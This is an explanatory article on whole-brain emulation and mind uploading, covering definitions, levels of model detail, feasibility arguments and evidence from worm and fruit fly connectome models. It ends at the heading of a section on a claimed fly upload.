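# Whole-brain emulation and mind uploading: feasibility, neural interfaces and the risk of wireheading

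## What it would mean to emulate a brain

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular brain in software by copying its causal workings, so that the copy behaves as the original would. When the brain belongs to a person who hopes to live on as the copy, people usually call it mind uploading. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being or any other animal. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, listed the engineering requirements for what had been mostly a subject for science fiction. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, assessed how many of those requirements neuroscience could now meet.

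Most proposals are for scan-and-copy, which means preserving a brain, imaging it destructively and building the emulation from the images. Gradual replacement would instead swap parts of a living brain for artificial equivalents, one after another. Wireheading is a hazard for anyone who becomes editable software. They might directly produce their own reward signal, which strengthens whatever they have just thought or done, at the expense of every other aim.

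### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its signals. Other cells cause small electrical changes in a neuron's branches. If these changes add up to enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre. A given neuron's spikes are all much alike, so what the neuron passes on depends mainly on when and how often it fires.

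The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where a gap about 20 to 30 nanometres wide separates one neuron from another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that crosses the gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect ranges from strong to almost none, depending on the synapse. Synapses also change with use. They strengthen or weaken, new ones grow and old ones disappear. The brain learns through these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. As far as anyone can tell, a brain keeps its memories largely in the same connections that do its processing.

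Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change the way many neurons respond instead of passing one message between two of them. The same circuit can behave differently depending on how much of a neuromodulator is present.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse. Researchers have complete connectomes for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. To run a connectome as a brain, they would also need to specify how strong each synapse is, how each neuron responds to its inputs and what the neuromodulators are doing.

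### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish simulation from emulation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the processes that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

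Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x, which changes at each step according to a rule f that depends on the current state and the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first if it starts close enough to the first system's state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

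If an emulation had to keep matching its original's behavior, brains would be ruled out. In a chaotic system, two copies that start in slightly different states soon diverge, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the real brain might have. Such an emulation would say things its original could well have said, but it would not predict what the original will say next week.

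Whether a program counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. A program that lets a modern computer run software for an old one usually reproduces the bits in the old machine's memory and the way its processor handled them, but ignores the electronics. It emulates the old machine at the level of bits but only simulates it at the level of voltages. So anyone who claims to have emulated a brain should say at what level, and give a reason to think that nothing below that level matters.

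Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can generate new entries in the author's style, with the author's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would contain the physical trace of the memory and retrieve it, or else report that there is nothing there. A diary captures so little of a brain's complexity that a great many different brains could have written the same pages, and the text alone is not enough to identify which one did.

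(People invent childhood memories too, of course. A good emulation would sometimes do the same, but it would tend towards its original's false memories and not somebody else's.)

### Scales for judging a brain model

Zanichelli and colleagues offer two sets of scales for judging whether a model has crossed from one category into the other. Four scales cover what the model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those its makers fitted it to, and whether it can go on learning for seconds, days or years. The other seven cover what is inside it, and their top row is labelled "minimal brain emulation".

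| What the scale measures | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Model of each neuron | Undefined | Several compartments per neuron |
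| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster |

(A compartment is a stretch of the neuron with its own voltage. Cruder models treat the whole cell as a single point.)

No existing model reaches the top level of the scale, which is called "minimal". The team rated published brain models on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on all ten, and that some of the features were missing from every model.

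A model that reached that point would still need to be tested. The seven scales describe what kinds of parts a model has, but not whether the numbers attached to those parts are correct. A model with every synapse in the right place and every neuron divided into compartments, but with the wrong synaptic strengths, would meet every criterion in the right-hand column and might produce only seizures. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, determined by comparing the model's predictions with measurements from the real animal.

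Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, often more than the available recordings can determine, so several incompatible settings fit the same data. Confusingly, the guide also lists almost the same requirements as the table (it adds a virtual body and relaxes the timing from microseconds to milliseconds) and calls the result a "biologically faithful" emulation, whereas in the report that Schons led, a model can meet the minimum without being faithful to anything.

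Researchers use the term "whole brain" loosely, so Zanichelli and colleagues define it numerically. They count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. For recordings of living brains, a later summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* uses a higher threshold of more than 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

These are conventions, and the 90% figure is lax for a human brain. By Schons's count, about 68 billion of our 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for helping to coordinate movement. That leaves 18 billion elsewhere. A model could omit 8.6 billion neurons, nearly half of those outside the cerebellum, and still qualify as whole-brain, though it would not be an acceptable copy of a person. Even in the worm, where 10% is about 30 neurons, losing a single well-placed one can visibly change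 behaviour.

### What counts as an upload

An upload is an emulation of one particular person or animal. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from what they call a species-generic emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An individual emulation's activity has to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the emulation has to keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation. Their criteria also include being conscious and being the same person, but they set both aside. People have also called a fruit fly model an upload, and whether it is one depends on evidence from small animals.

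The closest thing so far to an emulated human brain could easily be mistaken for a copy of a particular person. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. They based it on an MRI scan of Jianfeng Feng, the mathematician who led the work, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. The team had to extrapolate the wiring, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which is five to ten times too few according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The model is a generic human brain with the rough proportions of Feng's and none of his memories.

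A digital twin is a model that its makers keep correcting with new measurements from a living brain. Unlike an upload, which would have to run on its own, it needs the original brain to stay alive and connected.

A chatbot imitating a person is like the diary case, but with more data. Schons grants that the more of someone's writing and speech such a system has to learn from, the better it matches their word choices and opinions. In an article by the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, Schons described language models as "in a sense" brain simulators, whereas the Asimov Press essay rejects that label because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. The first usage is right by the report's own definition, which only requires a simulation to match outputs.

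### A processor copied from photographs

People have scanned and traced at least one complex information-processing device, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, and reproduced it in software without the original plans. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The chip's designers had drawn the layout by hand, and no digital version was available. Programmers knew very well which instructions the chip executed, but much less about the physical parts that carried them out.

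In the summer of 2009 a project called Visual6502 set out to recover them. As *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes, the team photographed the surface of the chip through a microscope and assembled the pictures into one large image. Then they stripped the chip down to its lowest layer, photographed that, and aligned the two images. From these they drew the outline of every component in every layer, more than 20,000 in all. They then worked out the circuit by applying a few simple rules about which shapes touch or overlap. They made eight errors and corrected each as they went. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the result amounts to a list of all 3,510 transistors and what each one connects to, which is roughly the chip's connectome. In a fairly ordinary circuit simulator, the reconstructed chip could run old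 Atari games.

In the terms above, this is an emulation at the level of transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the software chip as an animal, with three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it. They had every advantage a neuroscientist could want, including access to the state of every transistor at every moment.

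First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because those transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that only that game needed. In a brain, the same result might have been mistaken for evidence of a region dedicated to Donkey Kong.

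Other methods did little better. The switching of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of them had a direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products. A method for detecting how parts of the chip influence one another got some of the connections right but missed an obvious one in Pitfall. Jonas and Kording concluded that their analyses had found real structure but fell far short of explaining how a processor works.

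They only watched the games start up, because the simulator was too slow for actual play, and a wider range of tasks might have helped. Still, the chip ran well while the analyses failed. This fits a hypothesis that Sandberg and Bostrom rely on heavily: emulating a brain requires knowing its parts, their connections and the local rules by which they change, but not how the whole produces thought. They concede that some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

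The 6502 microprocessor differs from a brain in several ways that make it easier to emulate. It has one type of transistor, with three terminals, and engineers already knew exactly how it responds to its inputs, so once the team had the wiring, they had nearly everything they needed to emulate the chip. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, each noisy and with vastly more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording note that the techniques for mapping connections do not show what each neuron does with the signals it receives.

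A brain, unlike a processor, rewires itself as it runs, so an emulation needs the rules of plasticity as well as an accurate snapshot. A brain also stores memories in its wiring, so tracing errors could damage the memories the copy was meant to preserve. The Visual6502 team didn't have this problem because games were stored outside the chip, so they could recover the processor alone and load any program they liked. They could also check their results against the published instruction set and plenty of working 6502s. Scan-and-copy destroys the only original, leaving no working brain to compare with the emulation.

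## The argument that a human brain can be emulated

The people who copied the 6502 knew before they started that software could do what the chip did, because the chip was itself built to compute. Nobody knows this about a brain, so anyone who proposes to copy one has to argue for it. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions that their proposal needs. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), made several of the same assumptions on the way to asking whether an upload would be conscious. Together they give an argument with five premises:

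1. A person's mental life depends on physical processes in the brain.
2. A computer can reproduce those processes accurately enough.
3. There is a level of detail below which differences either average out or allow a simple summary.
4. At that level, it is possible to read from a brain the details that make one person different from another.
5. The resulting model is small enough to run.

If all five are true, someone could build a copy that behaves as the original might have. Whether the copy would be conscious, or the same person, is a separate question.

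### Minds, brains and bodies

The first premise does not require physicalism, the view that everything depends on physical facts. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism a convenient assumption but not a necessary one. Chalmers, for example, thinks that a complete physical description of a mouse would still leave open what it is like to be one. Yet he expects a good enough upload to be conscious, because he thinks consciousness goes with the right causal organisation, whatever the material. The premise would be false if a soul made neurons fire when their physical inputs would not, since an emulation would then lack one of the causes of the original brain's behaviour.

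The words "in the brain" are harder to defend. People's moods and appetites also depend on their hormones, blood sugar, immune system and gut, which has its own large network of neurons. A copy of only the brain would omit all of this. An emulation with no body would probably fare badly, since people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

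Sandberg and Bostrom's answer is to simulate the body too, but in less detail. The body acts on the brain through nerves and through chemicals in the blood, so the simulated body has to deliver the right signals, but organs such as the liver need not be simulated in full. They estimate that human body chemistry involves roughly 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, and most of their levels change over seconds or longer, which is slow compared with a neuron's activity. A model that also had to track how the body's proteins interact would be far bigger, since one estimate they cite puts the number of interactions at about 650,000.

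The spinal cord is harder to replace with a generic part, because it learns. An emulation without the person's own cord would lose some of the body control the person had learned. It might adapt to a standard cord, but Sandberg and Bostrom think this could take months of the emulation's own time, with its simulated body more or less paralysed in the meantime. Scanning the original cord would add little work, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons. They also point out that people with spinal injuries remain the same people.

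The objection from the body adds to what an emulation must model. Even a powerful hormone is a chemical that a model can include. Copying a particular person is harder than emulating a generic human. For example, if a man with an overactive thyroid woke up with standard simulated hormones, he might well not feel like himself.

### Computability

The case for the second premise starts from the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, can compute anything that a physical system can. If the thesis is true and the brain's activity is a computation in this sense, some program can reproduce that activity, though it might take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

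Chalmers describes an emulation in which each neuron has a computational stand-in that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Any other parts that matter also have stand-ins, and all of them are connected in the same way as the originals. He calls the result a functional isomorph of the brain. He concedes that if even one neuron responded to its inputs in a way that no program could reproduce, a program could not be a functional isomorph. He assumes that no neuron does this, so his argument gives people who doubt that assumption no reason to accept it.

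The physicist Roger Penrose doubts that a computer could emulate a human brain. He argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules could prove, so their brains must be doing something that no computer can. He looks for the explanation in a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have. Critics usually reply that Gödel's theorem, which he relies on, applies only to rules that never contradict themselves, and that mathematicians make mistakes. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that a clear example of a mental ability beyond any Turing machine would rule out emulation on an ordinary computer, but nobody has produced one that most researchers accept.

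Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist who has worked with Penrose, proposed that the quantum effects occur in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. If the brain were just a quantum computer, it would still be computable, because an ordinary computer can work through the equations of quantum mechanics given enough time. But the computer would have to be impossibly large. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each held a single quantum bit and all of them worked together, an ordinary computer would need about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to keep track of them. A quantum computer might be able to emulate such a brain, and Hameroff discussed emulating a mind along these lines in 1987.

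There is little reason to think brains rely on quantum computation. Useful quantum states collapse quickly in warm, wet surroundings. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that they would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, and even the longest of these times is about ten billion times shorter than the timescale of neural activity. Supporters reply that something may protect the states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), adds that quantum computers are good at tasks like factoring enormous numbers, which would not have helped our ancestors survive. He also doubts that a conscious quantum computer would be any less mysterious than a conscious ordinary one.

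A more common worry is that brains are analogue and computers digital, but a computer can represent a neuron's smoothly varying voltage well enough if it rounds more finely than the brain's own noise. Storing a quantity in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly swing by millivolts over a background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of something like 100 to 1, or 40 decibels. Seven bits would cover that, and ordinary software uses 32 or 64. In theory, a system with infinitely precise quantities could compute things that no Turing machine can, but the brain is unlikely to have such precision because the random motion of its molecules creates noise.

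### Scale separation

A program that followed every particle in a brain might satisfy the premises so far, but nobody could run it. Emulation is practical only if most of that detail doesn't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that a system's large, slow behaviour does not depend on the details of events at much smaller and faster scales.

In some systems, a gap between scales makes it possible to predict large-scale behavior without simulating the small-scale details. The atoms in a laser interact with light in complicated ways, but physicists can predict how the beam's patterns grow and decay using equations that leave out the individual atoms. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, so predicting its large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains, like turbulent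 fluids, had no such gap at any scale.

To say where the gap might lie, they adapted a scale that John Fiala proposed at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It runs from the most abstract kind of model to the most detailed.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and rules for handling it, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, wired in the pattern common to the species |
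| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, and the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment |
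| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models further down the table require more computing power but less understanding of how the mind works. Scientists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but a brain contains far too many of them to simulate. A model at level 1 would run easily, but writing it would require knowing how the whole mind works. The fifth premise, that the model is small enough to run, therefore depends on how far down the table an emulation has to go.

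In an informal poll, the workshop's participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two people thought that something more abstract might be enough. Two others thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of the work could move to level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. Sandberg and Bostrom also settled on levels 4 to 6, but did not rule out deeper ones.

This was an informal poll of people who had come to discuss how to emulate brains, and one of them, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later criticized the report that followed. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that those involved largely agreed it was not a roadmap, despite its subtitle. It concentrated on collecting structural data and did not tackle system identification, which means working out what an unknown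 component does from its inputs and outputs. Koene considers this fundamental to choosing a level of detail for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing 18 years after the workshop, still found experts divided over whether emulating neurons would be enough or individual molecules would have to be included.

Averaging over molecules could simplify a model of a synapse, but it could also fail. About 200 kinds of molecule help strengthen and weaken synapses. Much of this machinery may consist of duplicate routes to a few basic functions, such as starting a change and then maintaining it, so a handful of variables per synapse might be enough. But many synapses sit on tiny bulbs that hold very few copies of some molecules. In a space smaller than a femtolitre (a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across), a chemical switch that would be stable in a larger space can flip by chance. An average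 concentration would not capture these flips. A model could perhaps include their probability without tracking every molecule, and it would still be a summary.

One level up, models of a neuron's spikes offer an encouraging example of simplification. The standard detailed equations take about 1,200 arithmetic operations for each simulated millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, reduced them to a two-variable model that takes 13 and reproduced at least as many of the firing features on his checklist. However, this comparison leaves out the neuron's branches, where signals can interact in ways that make a single cell act like a small network. Sandberg and Bostrom think it possible that no model treating the cell as a point can capture this.

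They also rated 13 possible complications for how likely an emulation was to need them and how much trouble they would cause. The ratings are suspiciously convenient, because they rated everything they thought likely to matter, such as undiscovered neuromodulators, as a minor problem, and everything that might be a profound problem, such as quantum computation, as very unlikely to matter. A "minor" problem could also still involve a lot of work. Adding one more neuromodulator to the software would be easy, but Sandberg and Bostrom themselves describe modelling how all these chemicals act on neurons as "a sizeable challenge", and neuroscientists already knew of more than 200 at the time.

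### Chaos and noise

Brains can amplify very small differences. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. A copy will therefore eventually diverge from its original, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom require only that it behave as the original might have.

Suppose someone copied a woman at noon and put her and the copy in identical rooms. By evening they would probably be saying different things. But the woman would also say different things if she lived through the same afternoon twice, with a few molecules bouncing differently in her synapses. Requiring the copy to match her behavior on one particular evening would therefore set a stricter standard than she could meet herself.

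The copy needs noise of the right kind and amount to stay within the range of what the original person might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a good random-number program to be enough, and the copy's makers could always attach a physical source of randomness. The makers would have difficulty only if what looks like noise in the brain actually carried information.

The size of the model's errors is a more serious concern. Even an error smaller than the noise may do harm, because noise pushes a neuron in both directions while a wrong setting always pushes it the same way, so the effects could build up. If every neuron in an emulation were slightly too excitable, the emulation might seem normal at first but not over a month. Brains can correct themselves, and an emulation would be able to as well if its makers got the rules of plasticity right, but nobody has shown how much error it could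 correct.

### Reading a particular brain

A model of people in general could use typical values, but a copy of one person needs that person's own. The workshop's participants disagreed about how much more detail this requires. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, while others thought at least level 5.

Neurons in a preserved brain don't fire, so whatever the person was holding in mind would be lost, along with other short-lived chemical traces. The copy would probably wake with no memory of the last moments before preservation. The rest should survive this loss of activity. People have recovered after nearly drowning in water cold enough to stop their brain activity temporarily, and they were still themselves. Work on small animals has begun to show whether a scan of the remaining structure also reveals how strong each synapse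 is and how each neuron responds.

Aaronson raises the possibility that some of what matters is unreadable in principle. Ordinary practical obstacles don't interest him here, since enthusiasts can always imagine better scanners. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics is different, because no scanner could get around it. A quantum bit has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine the chances of finding a 0 or a 1. Measuring it yields one or the other and destroys the rest of the information. A copying machine would have to take this bit, together with a blank one, and produce two bits in the same state:

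(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ → α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The right-hand side contains α², αβ and β². But quantum states evolve linearly, which can't produce these products of α and β. Therefore, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

In what Aaronson calls the freebit picture, a few quantum states in the world today go back to the Big Bang without having passed through anything large enough to be measured without disturbing it. Nobody could know these states or even assign them reliable probabilities. If one of them reached a brain, chaos might amplify it enough to determine whether a neuron fired, and no machine could then predict the person's choices even as probabilities. Light from a laser would not qualify, because a predictor could examine the laser. Radiation left over from the early universe is a better candidate, but it was released about 380,000 years after the Big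 Bang, so the state would have had to survive until then. It would also be odd if people lost a kind of freedom in a deep mine because the rock blocked this radiation.

Aaronson is sceptical of this picture. He claims only that it is coherent and open to refutation, and that nobody yet knows whether brains are copyable in this sense. Even if the picture is right, emulation might still work. If the uncopyable states only settled close decisions, a copy could not predict the person perfectly, but it could still do things the person might have done. The problem would be much worse if those states held memories or character, but Aaronson considers the evidence overwhelming that the brain stores its information in ordinary, non-quantum form.

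The theorem also allows an unknown quantum state to be moved, as long as the original is destroyed. Physicists can do this by a method called quantum teleportation. A person whose identity depended on such states could not be backed up, but the theorem alone would not rule out moving that person once, into a suitable quantum machine.

### Which premises experiments can settle

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, describes Sandberg and Bostrom as defending philosophical assumptions that whole-brain emulation needs. They would say it needs few, because in their view even an emulation good enough to take over someone's job requires no strong metaphysical commitments.

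The dependence of mind on brain is the most philosophical of the five premises, because no experiment could establish physicalism in general. But emulation needs only the narrower claim that neurons respond only to physical causes, and neurons that regularly fired without a physical cause would be evidence against it. Computability is also partly philosophical. The physical Church-Turing thesis covers every possible physical system, so no number of tests could prove it, though one good counterexample would refute it. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that if emulations kept failing for no other apparent reason, this would be some evidence against computability in brains.

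Whether scale separation holds is a question for experiment, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the same about which biological details are essential. Researchers can model the same small circuit at several levels of detail and see where adding more stops improving the match. To test whether a scan can capture the details specific to an individual brain, they can train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers the training. To test Aaronson's worry, physicists and cosmologists would need to trace the routes by which a quantum state could get from the early universe into a brain. If every route passed through something measurable, his picture would be false. Once the necessary level of detail is known, engineers can work out whether the model is small enough to run.

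A successful emulation would be easier to interpret than a failed one. An emulation might fail because it has too little detail, because a synapse was misread or, just conceivably, because the original brain relies on a process that no program can reproduce. Its makers could not tell which from the failure alone. They would have a better chance of finding out with an animal small enough to have nearly all its neurons recorded while it was alive.

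## Whether a wiring diagram is enough: the worm and the fly

In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. If such a diagram were enough for an emulation, someone should have built a faithful digital worm by now, but nobody has. The fruit fly's map is far larger and dates only from 2024, yet in March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fly. These two animals offer the best tests so far of the premises that fine detail stops mattering below some level and that a scan can capture what makes one brain different from another.

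### Why there is still no digital worm

Researchers have been trying to simulate the whole worm through an international project called OpenWorm. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described a modular design, so that anyone with better data could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. By the time a second overview, also titled *OpenWorm* (2018), appeared, the project had connected a network of model neurons to a simulated soft body that moves through fluid or gel.

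BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also simulates a brain, body and environment together. According to *From small brains to smart machines* (2026), a review of worm research and AI, the brain model uses the shapes of real neurons, the connectome and physiological measurements, and the body has realistic muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real one does. The review suggests that such a model could replace some slow experiments on live worms. But moving towards a target is only one behaviour, and to replace experiments the model would have to correctly predict the results of ones that its makers hadn't used to build it.

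The map itself is part of the difficulty because it shows which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or, in many cases, whether they excite or inhibit. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how neurons affect one another. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with a pulse of light and glowed when active. Then they held each worm still, switched on one neuron at a time for up to half a second, and watched the others for 30 seconds. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

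For comparison, they simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. They took the connection strengths from the anatomy, estimated the signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

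To test whether the map was right and only the strengths and signs were wrong, the team had a computer find the ones that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor.

Neurons send some of the missing signals by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells the neurons don't touch. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet many neurons responded when the team stimulated it. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, responses in three of the neuron types shrank or vanished. The team found 53 other pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, some in under a second.

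Several caveats apply to the mismatch. The engineered worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less. The simulation's assumptions about timing could be wrong. Drifting chemicals may also matter more in an animal a millimetre long than in a large brain, where they have further to travel. But some of the discrepancies don't depend on any simulation, since many pairs of neurons with a direct connection showed no detectable signal.

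In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT, argues that the failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure alone wouldn't prove this, because the modellers might have done a poor job. The measurements by Randi and colleagues are better evidence. Deng would add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves.

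Modellers have started to use the new measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates only a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and compares their responses with the measured ones. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) also compares its results with the measured map, but its simulations still leave out signalling outside synapses.

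None of this refutes scale separation. A model could include a chemical's effect on distant neurons without tracking every molecule. But it would have to specify which neurons release the chemical and which have receptors for it, and a map of synapses doesn't provide either.

### One equation for every neuron in a fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a working model from a version of this map, using nearly the simplest assumptions possible.

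Every neuron in the model obeys the same equations. Neuron i has a voltage vᵢ and an incoming drive gᵢ, which change as follows:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

In the first equation, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts unless the drive pushes it away. In the second, the drive fades. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so an input is mostly gone before the voltage has fully responded to it. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

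When a neuron fires, it changes the drive of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per connecting synapse, after 1.8 milliseconds. Whether the change is positive or negative depends on which neurotransmitter the firing neuron releases, which a separate machine-learning system had predicted from the electron microscope images. With these numbers, a single spike arriving on its own would need to come through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

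The 0.275 was the only free parameter. The team took the other values from earlier work on flies and did not train the model on any task. No neuron in the model fires spontaneously, so nothing happens until someone activates one.

To simulate a taste of sugar, the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. So the result depended on the fly's wiring, not just on the network's size and its mix of strong and weak connections.

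They then tested the model's predictions in live flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

| Prediction | Result in live flies |
|---|---|
| Activating any of 11 cell types extends the proboscis | 10 of the 11 did |
| Activating any of 95 other cell types does not | 91 did not, 4 did |
| Silencing any of 6 neuron types weakens the response to water | 5 of the 6 did |
| Silencing any of 5 others has no such effect | 4 had none, 1 did |
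| A little-understood group of taste neurons, Ir94e, suppresses the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar | Confirmed |
| One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae strongly activates a neuron for grooming, and another group does not | Confirmed |

The grooming result is especially impressive because both groups connect directly to the grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78, so from the counts alone you would expect both to activate it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, and these cancel the group's effect. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly. The Ir94e result was also surprising, since earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt.

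The model was also wrong about some cell types. Activating a type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitor, which has no effect in a model where every neuron starts out silent. The model also failed to predict the importance of a type called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea uses a neuropeptide, a slow chemical messenger. In the Usnea cells alone, they blocked the gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, and this had the same effect as silencing the cells.

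Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were consistent with experiment. Nearly two thirds of these came from the screen of 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but a model that always predicted no effect would have been right about 92, or 87%. The team points out this imbalance and reports 84% agreement without the screen. That is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, but all the predictions concern feeding and antennal grooming.

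Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the mapped wiring of 64 types of visual neuron. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The trained network matched recordings of neural activity from about 25 independent studies that they had not used in training. The wiring narrowed the possibilities enough for training to find a solution close to the real one, though it wasn't sufficient by itself.

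This supports scale separation, at least for a few circuits at a coarse level. It is much weaker evidence that a scan can capture an individual. Shiu's team drew their predictions from one female fly's map and confirmed them in other flies, so the model captured something flies have in common. An upload would also need to capture whatever made the mapped fly different from the others.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

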